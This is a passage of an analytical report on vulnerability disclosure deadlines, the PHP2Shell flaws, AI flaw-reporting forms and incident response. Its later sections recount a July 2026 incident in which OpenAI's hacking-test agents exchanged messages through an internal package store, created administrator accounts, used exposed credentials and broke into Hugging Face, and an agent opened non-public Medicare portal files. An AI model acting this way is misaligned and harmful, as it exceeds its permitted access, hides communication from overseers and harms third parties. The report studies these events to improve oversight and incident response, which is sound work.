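| Deadline | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 days for the rest | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | None |
| Extra time | 14 days on request if the vendor is making progress; more for unusually difficult repairs | None, apart from rare exceptions | Open-ended |
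| If a patch comes early | Publishes when the patch appears, but usually holds back full technical details for 30 days | Keeps the date, unless the vendor asks for publication | Usually publishes only with the vendor's consent |
| If attackers already use the flaw | 7 days, plus 7 on request | Follows Google's separate policy for such flaws | May publish without consent |
| If the vendor doesn't answer | Turns to a coordinator after 15 days; publishes at the deadline | Publishes at the deadline | May inform a coordinator or publish |
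| Severity | Sets the deadline | Doesn't affect the deadline | No fixed role |

Anthropic's old policy set a 90-day disclosure deadline for every flaw. If a vendor did not respond within 30 days, Anthropic turned to a coordinator, and it waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. According to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), reports made before 1 January keep their old deadlines.

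The shorter deadlines exclude findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS-Scanner, and the announcement doesn't give another deadline for these. The excluded group may be large, because most of Anthropic's reports so far skipped the outside review. Anthropic has also been slow to enforce its existing deadline. It acknowledged that some critical and high-severity flaws were still unpublished more than 90 days after it had reported them, and it is giving the maintainers another 30 days before it publishes the reports on its dashboard.

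In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explains that Project Zero now publishes a vulnerability a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists, so a program can calculate the date. The team has abolished both the 14-day grace period and the 30-day wait after a patch. It simplified the rule because it now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and because it often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree whether one bug was fixed. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* adds that some vendors now temporarily switch off the affected code instead of patching it, which is a further complication.

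As of July 2026, OpenAI's policy still included the sentence "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." When it chose this approach, OpenAI expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might need more time and closer work with maintainers. It may still publish without the vendor's consent if it has credible evidence of attacks, can't reach the vendor, or thinks the vendor hasn't acted with appropriate diligence. This flexibility helps a vendor with a difficult repair, but OpenAI has to judge every case, and the vendor can't know when OpenAI will publish. Project Zero gave up case-by-case decisions because it had too many cases, and OpenAI expects its own caseload to grow.

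### One bug, two schedules

Suppose a developer's model finds the missing check in the parcel add-on, and the developer reports it as high severity on 1 March 2027. The publication date depends on the developer's policy and on what the two volunteers do.

| What the maintainers do | Under Anthropic's policy | Under Project Zero's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Coordinator on 16 March; publication on 31 March | Publication on 30 April |
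| Work on a fix, but need more time | Publication on 14 April | Publication on 30 April |
| Release a patch on 20 March | Public notice on 20 March; full details on 19 April | Full details on 30 April |
| Release a patch on 10 April, during the extension | Public notice on 10 April; full details on 10 May | Full details on 30 April |

Anthropic's deadline comes a month before Project Zero's if maintainers do nothing, but Anthropic can publish the full details later than Project Zero would. A patch resets Anthropic's date, so shops get 30 days to install the update however late the volunteers finish it. A patch doesn't change Project Zero's date, so if that date were 30 April, shops would have 41 days to install a patch released on 20 March but one day to install a patch released on 29 April. In 2028, Project Zero would make a report from 1 March public on 31 March, and shops would have 11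 days to install a patch released on 20 March.

Anthropic doesn't define how the details it publishes when a vendor misses the deadline differ from the "full technical details" it holds back after a patch. A general description of a complicated flaw may reveal little, but one sentence about order numbers would tell a thief enough to exploit the flaw in the parcel add-on.

The change also shortens the longest ordinary wait between a report and full details, without extensions, from about 135 days to 75. The 180 days suggested earlier for keeping logs of high-risk work would still cover this wait, but the main reason for keeping them that long is now the delay in discovering incidents.

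### The risk that somebody else finds the flaw

While a report is private, somebody else may discover the same flaw. If the chance of this is p on each day, and stays constant, the chance that it happens within n days is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the daily chance were 0.5 percent, for example, the risk would be 1 − 0.995⁹⁰, or about 36 percent, over 90 days and 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14 percent, over 30 days. Shortening the deadline from 90 to 30 days would therefore remove more than half of the risk, provided the vendor finishes the fix in that time.

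Anthropic reports that it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate. Older measurements are far below the assumed figure. In 2017, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, estimated that outsiders would find about 5.7 percent of a stock of secret vulnerabilities within a year. The same year, Schneier and two colleagues estimated 15 to 20 percent from bug records. At a constant daily rate, these estimates imply a risk of roughly 1 to 5 percent over 90 days. Both predate the models that now find vulnerabilities, so today's rate is probably higher, but they don't show by how much.

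The opposing risk is that the vendor misses the shorter deadline and the finder publishes a flaw that is still unfixed. Suppose every vendor with a 90-day deadline uses all 90 days. At the assumed rate, somebody else finds 36 percent of the flaws before the fix. With a 30-day deadline, vendors that finish on time face a risk of 14 percent, but everybody learns about the flaws of those that don't. If a share q of vendors finishes on time, the share of flaws that other people know about before the fix is:

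0.14q + (1 − q)

This is smaller than 0.36 only if q is above about 0.74. In other words, the shorter deadline helps only if about three in four vendors can meet it. The required share depends heavily on the rediscovery rate:

| Assumed daily chance of rediscovery | Risk over 30 days | Risk over 60 days | Risk over 90 days | Vendors that must meet a 30-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 3% | 4.4% | 97% |
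| 0.5% | 14% | 26% | 36% | 74% |
| 2% | 45% | 70% | 84% | 30% |

The calculation leaves out three things. Some people who rediscover a flaw report it, which does no harm, and one attacker's secret discovery is less dangerous than publication to everyone. Both suggest that even more vendors would have to meet the deadline. But a vendor that finishes two days late exposes its users for only two days.

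Evidence is mixed on how many vendors can meet a 30-day deadline. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes Silvanovich telling critics that volunteer projects had fixed every bug her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. She didn't give the number of bugs, and Project Zero sends well-documented reports that maintainers take seriously.

Anthropic's numbers look much worse. It had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. By 2 November, 164 days later, maintainers had patched 629 of all the flaws it had ever reported. Even if all 629 were among the flaws reported by 22 May, that would be only 39 percent of them. The true share could be higher, since Anthropic's count misses some patches, but the gap between the two sets of numbers is large. A 30-day deadline looks workable for a modest number of carefully prepared reports but doubtful for thousands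 sent to maintainers with little spare time.

### PHP2Shell

The PHP2Shell case from October 2026 tests these arguments. PHP2Shell is the name for two critical flaws in PHP that could let an attacker take over a server. PHP runs on about 70 percent of the websites whose server language is known. The dates below come mostly from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the times of the leak from Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), and the details of the attempted attacks on Amazon's servers from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

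| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer sees the first signs of the problem behind one of the flaws. Nobody finds a way to exploit it, and work on a fix stalls repeatedly |
| 11 August 2026 | Calif, a security firm, and OpenAI each report that the problem is exploitable |
| 24 August | Wiz, a security firm that belongs to Google, reports further ways to exploit it |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempt to use the flaws |
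| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers start to circulate online, without technical details |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its demonstration by mistake |
| 21 October, from about 02:00 | Amazon's decoy servers record more attempts, apparently from several attackers |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, which supplies ready-built software, releases versions that include the fix |
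| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix, a day earlier than planned |

Three teams reported the same underlying problem within two weeks, which supports Anthropic's claim about rediscovery, though less strongly than it seems to. Calif was auditing PHP as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, so the two companies were looking at the same code at the same time. The PHP Foundation had also scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year and doesn't credit that scan with the discovery, so one strong model may still miss a flaw that another finds.

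The attempt on 17 October is harder to explain, because the known leaks came days later. Amazon suspects an attacker because the request came through a commercial anonymising network and the flaws were still secret, but it doesn't know how that person got the information. Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* points out that there is no evidence that AI was responsible. Somebody may have rediscovered the flaw, or one of the people who already knew about it may have leaked it. The person may not have been hostile, since security researchers also use anonymising networks. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* quotes the PHP Foundation's director as saying that nobody had reported exploitation before the fix. This is compatible with Amazon's account, because an attempt on a decoy is not a successful break-in.

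Good records could narrow down the explanations. A dated list of everyone who received the report, the patch or the CVE numbers would show who knew by 17 October. AI developers could also search their logs for other accounts that had found the same problem. On the day of the release, a developer that deleted logs after 30 days would have had none from before 21 September, which was almost six weeks after the first reports. Amazon similarly advised website owners to check their own logs from 17 October onwards.

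In this case, the fix came 71 days after the reports from Calif and OpenAI. Under Anthropic's new policy, the deadline would have been 10 September, or 24 September with the extension. Project Zero's 30-day rule would have led to publication on 10 September, and its 60-day rule on 10 October. Only its current 90-day rule, with a deadline of 9 November, would have left enough time for the fix.

The PHP Foundation had made the repair its top priority from 11 August, and several people worked on it full time, eventually through weekends. The flaws were in parts of PHP that nearly every request uses, and a careless fix could have broken many third-party extensions. Publishing the flaws in September, before they were fixed, would probably have done more harm than waiting. Anthropic reserves the right to adjust a deadline for exceptionally complex repairs, and this repair would have been a good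 case for doing so. Project Zero would have had to make one of its rare exceptions.

But the two years before August are an argument for deadlines. The PHP team had known of the underlying problem since 2024 and couldn't agree on a fix. Other work seemed more urgent because there was no known way to exploit the problem. The foundation called the delay a structural failure, caused by slow decisions and a lack of resources. The delay ended when outside reports proved the danger, and a deadline set in 2024 might have helped.

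### From patch to attack

Project Zero dropped its 30-day wait because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Silvanovich considers zero days between patch and exploit "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". She argues that if attackers already know the details, waiting only gives users a false sense of secrecy.

Recent cases mostly support her on speed. A severe flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites, became public in July 2026, and exploit code circulated within hours of the patch. Attacks followed in less than two days, according to Searchlight Cyber, whose researcher had found the flaw. DonanımHaber's *PHP açıklarına yönelik saldırıların günler önce başladığı ortaya çıktı* reports that CJ Moses, who heads security at Amazon's cloud business, thinks AI can let attackers act within hours or even minutes. After the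 PHP patch, the internet company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attack attempts in 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and later millions.

However, few of these attempts seem to have succeeded at first. In TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026), Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security said that most of the public exploit code didn't work reliably on real systems. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. More serious cases followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that the security company Check Point had found attacks on its own security gateways, dating back to 30 October, in which intruders installed backdoors and destructive tools.

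A patch therefore quickly shows attackers where to look, but for a difficult flaw they may need days or weeks to build a working exploit, and a finder's full technical explanation could still help them during that time. This favours Anthropic's 30-day wait over publishing the details on a fixed date that may fall just after the patch. The wait matters less for a simple flaw, such as the one in the parcel add-on, because the repaired code shows attackers all they need.

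Even 30 days isn't long enough for many users. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) cites data from Censys, a company that scans the internet, showing that more than half of over 50 million exposed PHP servers were still unpatched in November, four weeks after the fix. The figure is uncertain because some suppliers add a fix to an old version without changing its number, so outside scans can count patched servers as unpatched. But PHP had no official fix for versions older than 8.2, and according to Tom's Hardware, nearly 73 percent of installations ran versions well past the end of support. Their owners needed to upgrade, and no plausible disclosure date would have given them enough time.

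### Burnout, priorities and slow repairs

Critics of the shorter deadlines worry most about maintainers. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, predicted that Project Zero's policy would make software maintainers "burn out and give up", according to ITPro. Silvanovich's figures on volunteer projects only partly address this concern, because they cover one finder's reports and maintainers have to handle reports from every finder. Between 1 July and mid-October, the PHP team published 15 CVEs and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

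Anthropic offers maintainers suggested patches, free scans, and six months of its Claude Ultra subscription for those who qualify. But several finders can still overwhelm a project even if each keeps to the pace it agreed to. If the add-on's volunteers can repair two flaws a month, and three finders each send them two on the same day with a 30-day deadline, four flaws will become public before they are fixed. Finders would have to coordinate to prevent this, which neither Anthropic's policy nor Project Zero's provides for.

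Vendors consulted by Project Zero feared that strict deadlines would distort their priorities. If a customer tells volunteer maintainers about a flaw that exposes payment details, and a developer reports a less serious one with a deadline, the maintainers may fix the less serious flaw first to avoid its publication. Vendors also warned that some companies would stop trying to fix a flaw if they couldn't meet the deadline.

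Project Zero responded by reducing the deadline in steps, hoping vendors would speed up all their repairs and not only those with a deadline. Ivan Milenkovic, a vice-president at the security company Qualys, called the vendors' objection fair, but told Infosecurity Magazine that "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline". His argument is persuasive for flaws that attackers are likely to find, but it doesn't help a vendor that already has a worse flaw to fix. Finders could reduce this problem by granting an extension to vendors that show they are working on a more severe flaw. Anthropic's 14-day extension depends on progress towards fixing the reported flaw, so it wasn't written for this case.

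Some systems can't be updated quickly even when a patch exists. The operator of a power station may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and fixing a flaw in a shared technical standard may require many companies to agree on a change. Anthropic will negotiate a schedule with the vendor in such cases. Project Zero has made exceptions for hardware, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, and will occasionally make more. Project Zero also encourages vendors to plan protections other than a patch, since attackers may find a flaw before anyone reports it. PHP2Shell gives an example of this. Cloudflare reported that its web firewall protected customers by default, including those who hadn't updated PHP.

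Ordinary companies will also have to install updates faster. Milenkovic noted that a company that patches once a month now falls behind disclosure. Under Project Zero's 2028 rule, if a vendor received a report on 1 March and released the patch on 20 March, the details would become public on 31 March. A company that installs updates on the first day of each month would install the patch a day later.

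### Should severity set the date?

Anthropic gives vendors less time for severe flaws than for minor ones. Project Zero gives the same time for all flaws because, Silvanovich argues, severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it. She adds that vendors may choose not to fix a minor flaw, but it remains just as available to attackers.

A more severe flaw does more harm if an attacker discovers it secretly, which is a reason to publish sooner. It also does more harm if the finder publishes it before a fix exists, which is a reason to wait. If both harms increase in the same proportion, severity does not affect the best publication date, which depends instead on the rediscovery rate and the time the repair takes.

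Severity matters more when maintainers can't fix everything at once, because they need to know which flaw to repair first. They can work that out from deadlines that vary with severity. Project Zero doesn't need such deadlines because it says it reports only flaws of substantial severity. Anthropic reports flaws of every severity, so a single 30-day deadline would give a trivial flaw the same priority as a critical one. Attackers may also search harder for severe flaws, in which case severity would affect the chance of discovery after all.

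A deadline based on severity also gives maintainers a reason to argue for a lower rating. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who downgrades a flaw from high to medium gains 15 days. If there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw, the seven-day limit applies whatever the rating. Critical and high flaws have the same deadline, so disagreements between those two ratings don't affect the date. This is fortunate because outside firms often downgraded Claude's critical ratings.

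### Coordinators and the CVE system

Shorter deadlines also leave coordinators less time. Under Anthropic's old policy, a coordinator who received a report after 30 days without a reply had 60 days before publication. From January, a coordinator who receives a high-severity report after 15 days will have 15. If the coordinator takes five days to find a working address for the add-on's volunteers, the volunteers will have ten days to write, test and release a fix.

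Coordinators will probably also receive more cases, because some maintainers who would have answered in the third or fourth week will now miss the cut-off. As of 2 November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of Anthropic's reports. Some of these were recent, and some may already have gone to coordinators. But if each took a coordinator two hours, the total would be about 2,900 hours, or more than a year and a half of work for one person. Anthropic promises maintainers a sustainable pace but makes no such promise to coordinators. It could agree on a monthly limit with coordinators too, and send them the most severe cases first.

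The CVE system has to assign each published flaw a number. By late November 2026, VulnCheck, which analyses vulnerability data, had counted 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, about 300 a day and more than double the total for 2025. Anthropic hadn't reported 4,147 flaws that outside firms had confirmed for it. These would add about 4 percent to the count, not including its unexamined candidates.

CVE Numbering Authorities share the work of assigning CVE numbers, so the system can grow by adding more authorities, but its central services have been less reliable. NIST, which adds severity scores and product data to the records, fell far behind in 2024. In April 2025 the US government's contract with MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the catalogue, came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it.

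A CVE number also needs careful handling before publication. Syed and Khan treat the report to the vendor, the reservation of a CVE number, the public advisory and the publication of the CVE record as separate events, each with its own approval. PHP2Shell shows why reservation should have its own entry in the vulnerability record. The two reserved numbers contained no technical information, but when they began to circulate, false rumours about the release time and severity spread with them, and the PHP team brought the release forward by a day. Companies that package PHP for their users therefore had one less day to prepare.

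## Receiving outside reports and responding to incidents

A developer also needs to receive outside reports, because other people may notice problems that its monitoring has missed. A researcher may find a way past a model's safeguards, a user may see an agent do something nobody asked for, or a company may find traces of an AI agent in its own systems. The developer learns of these problems only if it has a working address for reports and staff who act on them.

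### Which reports AI companies accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies handle reports from outsiders. They took the companies from lists by the market research firm Gartner and looked for each one's disclosure policy, bug bounty rules or security contact. The sample includes model developers but also many companies that sell AI applications or tools. Of the 264 companies, 96 (36 percent) had no public way to report a flaw. The study sorts the companies into three groups:

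| Approach | Companies | What somebody with an AI flaw to report will find |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | Rules on which AI flaws the company wants to hear about, or a separate channel for them |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | A channel, but no mention of AI |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | A refusal to accept AI flaws, or no channel at all |

Companies that provide models did better than the rest. About half of them mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and only 8 percent had no reporting channel, compared with 68 percent of companies that sell data science platforms.

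Policies that mention AI were also more likely to promise a response within a stated time (65 percent, against 31 percent of the others) and to offer safe harbour (67 against 18 percent), a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Safe harbour matters more for AI than for ordinary software because, to prove that a model will write a forbidden exploit, a researcher usually has to make it write one, which breaks the terms of use.

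The most important result for dual-use capabilities is which flaws the companies accept. Piao and colleagues counted how often policies explicitly included or excluded each type:

| Type of flaw | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user shouldn't see | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Instructions hidden in material the model reads | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
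| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |

The companies therefore most want to hear about flaws that hurt them or their customers, and least want to hear about jailbreaks. Google excluded jailbreaks partly on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session. That is true of an offensive joke, but a user who obtains a working exploit can attack somebody else with it. OpenAI's policy excluded some AI issues because the company couldn't fix them directly. Even without a fix, it could suspend the account, adjust its monitors and search its logs for other people who used the same trick.

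These counts are small, and the policies date from August 2025 or earlier, so some will have changed. A policy also shows only what a company promises, not whether it responds to reports. The study also compared the policies with 320 public AI incidents and found that most of the incidents involved harmful content, while the policies concentrated on technical flaws. A form written for security researchers may be of little use to an ordinary person harmed by a model.

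### One form for several recipients

A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others, and there is little evidence that developers pass reports to their competitors. Someone who finds one therefore has to report it to each company separately. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields and that only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms asked whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to. Recipients said they needed this information to decide which reports to handle first.

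Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, released in June 2026, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could somebody with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If a reporter answers yes to the third question, the normal process ends and the form gives instructions for reporting elsewhere, because possessing such evidence can be a crime. The answers to the other two questions determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, but reporters can fill in up to 30.

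Suppose the four testers' agent strays from its target and gets into the systems of the shop's payment provider. An employee of the provider would answer yes, yes and no, and the form would then ask about the harm and possible attackers. The form produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format, which the employee can download or send to any of dozens of developers, coordinators and incident databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which avoids creating a single collection of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal. But each recipient holds a copy, so a reporter with a serious jailbreak should choose the recipients carefully.

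The form works best if the reporter knows which AI system was involved, because the software uses the model's name to suggest the right developer, but the payment provider probably has only times, network addresses and account names. Security researchers who tried early versions complained that some questions had no "unknown" option, and the team corrected this. A developer's own form should also accept a report that contains only an address and a time. If the developer logs the destinations that its agents contact, it can check whether one of them contacted that address at that time.

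There isn't yet much evidence about how well FLARE-AI works. The researchers in those trials reported real flaws they had found earlier, and their comments led to clearer terms and better form fields, but nobody has measured whether the system produces more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI covers 22 kinds of information, compared with 8 to 21 in the other forms, although Longpre and colleagues chose which kinds to count. It doesn't prepare reports for regulators, so a company with a legal duty to report still has to do that separately.

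### Steps after a report arrives

The payment provider's report reaches the developer on 10 May, with the addresses and times of the agent's visits. The developer's logs lead to the testers' account. It should then take eight steps:

1. Stop the activity. The developer ends the session and suspends the account's keys. It doesn't delete the account, because the account's history is evidence.
2. Suspend deletion of everything connected with the account. If the customer stores the text, the developer asks the customer in writing to do the same.
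3. Copy and hash the evidence. Besides the logs, this includes the agent's working files and the state of the machine it ran on. The copying has to happen before anyone wipes or rebuilds the machine.
4. Record who handles the copies. If an AI model reads them, the custody log should include its version and instructions.
5. Reconstruct the sequence of events by matching the developer's entries with the payment provider's.
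6. Tell those affected. The payment provider already knows, but the shop and the people whose payment data the agent opened may not.
7. Tell the authorities, within the period that the law sets.
8. Let outsiders check the developer's account against the evidence.

The developer should send a first notice before it has fully reconstructed the incident, and follow up with the remaining details later. This notice needs only the time of the access, the addresses and accounts the agent used, what the agent is known to have opened, and a person to contact. That is enough for the recipient to change its passwords and preserve its own logs.

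Preserving evidence also creates a privacy problem. If the agent opened a file of customers' card numbers, the numbers are in the developer's transcript. The developer should restrict access to that transcript, tell the payment provider what it contains, and agree with the provider on when to delete it.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their records

OpenAI and Hugging Face both had to respond to the attack of July 2026. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

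| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious network activity. Responders trace it to agents in a hacking test that are exchanging messages through the internal package store, and advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After the store breaks down, responders find an unauthorised user account and signs of administrator-level access. They take the store offline, preserve its storage and rebuild it |
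| 7 July | OpenAI resumes hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in the package store starts a new investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
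| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days after it ended. It said the attacker had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. It promised to directly contact anyone affected, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. But it didn't know whose agent was responsible. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attacker only as an autonomous agent system.

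OpenAI made the connection because its responders had preserved evidence before cleaning up. After the alert on 19 July, they discovered that the agents had been storing files in someone's account at an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They saved these files before removing them from public view, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account.

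The credentials, the server name and the account matched across the two companies' records. If the responders had deleted the public files, they would have lost the clue that prompted the call. The companies had already been in touch on 17 July, but only about OpenAI's data as a customer. If they had compared server names then, they might have made the connection three days earlier.

*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company's own reconstruction, describes how the company afterward sorted the recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters.

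### Warnings that didn't reach the right people

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings or failed to act on them. The table shows that part of the problem was that people didn't pass on what they knew. Responders knew by 27 June that the agents were using the package store as a message board. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to the 5 July breakdown didn't know that the board existed or what it meant. In late May, another internal team had already seen the agents exchanging messages.

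A shared incident file for each system could have helped, because anyone who investigated the package store in July would have found the notes from May and June. An entry should also give the reason for letting a test continue, so the next responder can tell whether that reason still holds.

Responders saved a copy of the old store's storage on 5 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that rebuilding the store cleared the agents' message board as a side effect. Without the copy, OpenAI would probably have struggled to establish that the agents had first written a file there on 20 April.

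Under OpenAI's new rules, its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Staff are on call around the clock for the most severe alerts, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the test had continued.

OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different incident, because OpenAI improved it using lessons from this one.

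Shutting down the agents also took longer than OpenAI first reported. On 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down everything running on the family of models mainly responsible. It then found another copy of a model from that family in use, which it shut down on 29 July. Responders therefore need an inventory of every running copy of a model before an incident happens. OpenAI encrypted the models and put them in restricted storage, which preserves them as evidence.

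### Early statements and later corrections

OpenAI (2026) published its first account a day after it made the connection, so some of it was provisional. On 21 July it described one of the models as "pre-release", but a week later it explained that this model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The first account also said the motive for the attack was to steal the test's solutions, which didn't match METR's later findings.

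Publishing quickly and making these changes later was reasonable, because Hugging Face and other potential victims could act on the first account even though it was wrong about the motive. OpenAI added dated updates above the original text instead of silently rewriting it, so readers can still see what the company said and when.

The 28 July update also showed that more people needed to be told. During the attack, the agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and staging point and another for storage, and only read the other two. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the services directly. The account holders are affected too, so a notice to a service should include enough detail for the service to find and warn them.

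### What the outside investigators could see

On 29 July, METR agreed with OpenAI that a team of two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research would answer seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, and whether they tried to hide it. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

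According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR said a fuller inquiry would also examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. That could take weeks or months. METR accepted that a narrower investigation, such as the one at OpenAI, could establish basic facts sooner.

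The review also covered a narrow period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the dates as 7 to 13 July. The official start date was 26 June, but METR reports that nearly all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later.

One of METR's two main sources was a copy that OpenAI made of the agents' message board on 20 July. It contained about 20 million files and folders. METR worked with the 1.2 million whose names began with the agents' usual prefix. It examined the rest with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they weren't deliberate messages.

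The other source was the agents' transcripts, which OpenAI selected by keyword search. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts that mentioned things connected with steps in the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's internal systems. This kind of search finds attackers but is likely to miss agents that read the message board without joining the attack. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI searched more broadly for hacking-test runs between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set.

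The narrower selection made a difference. METR had assumed that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in the agents' project. It learned only on the third visit that PHASEONE was an agent, and that one of that agent's successors had organised much of the work.

METR stated several limits:

- It couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself and had to request data. It interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.
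- It couldn't run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had locked away, so it couldn't test how the model would behave in other circumstances.
- Agents had also exchanged files on outside services, which the copy of the board didn't include. METR thought this was a small share of the communication.
- By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it. METR saw no successful deletion of messages but couldn't rule it out.
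- The AI agents that read most of the material for METR ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in their analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

The last problem is fairly easy to remedy. Another developer's open-weight model could review a sample of the same transcripts on OpenAI's own computers, so the data wouldn't have to leave the company. Investigators could then read the transcripts on which the two models disagreed.

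OpenAI also controlled part of what METR could publish. It could remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas METR's private report had more than 100. METR was satisfied that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

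A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and wanted legislation to require it if companies don't volunteer. The criticism is fair about the scope, since OpenAI had to agree to every question, but less fair about the evidence, because OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it more data.

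Outsiders could have more control even under a voluntary arrangement, without the developer having to publish anything. They could write the search that selects the transcripts, while the developer runs it and records how many transcripts it finds. The developer could also give them a hash of the complete collection at the start, so they could check later that nobody had changed it.

The two reports of 26 August don't independently confirm each other. OpenAI drew on METR's work for its report, while METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and hadn't agreed to check its claims.

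### The Medicare portal

METR's questions also did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern of incidents. On 18 June, eight days before the period under review began, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
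|---|---|---|
| Agent's access | From 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible | 20 July, after 9 days | August, after 44 to 74 days |
| OpenAI told the affected organisation | The same day | 10 September, 10 to 40 days later |
| Total delay | 9 days | 84 days |

Most of the Medicare delay was probably the time OpenAI took to discover the access, which better monitoring could shorten. After discovering it, OpenAI took at least ten more days to give notice. The Hugging Face case was easier in one respect, because the victim had already announced the attack and OpenAI was about to ask it to revoke credentials. With a government portal, OpenAI may have needed time to establish what the agent had opened and whom to contact. But a first notice doesn't need to be complete, and OpenAI could have corrected it later, as it did with its statement of 21 July.

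A victim that is notified late can also lose evidence. If the portal's operator kept server logs for 60 days, the entries for 18 June would have been deleted on 17 August, more than three weeks before the government heard from OpenAI. If it kept them for 90 days, it would have had six days after the notice to save them. Once the entries were gone, it would have had to rely on OpenAI's records to find out what OpenAI's agent had done.

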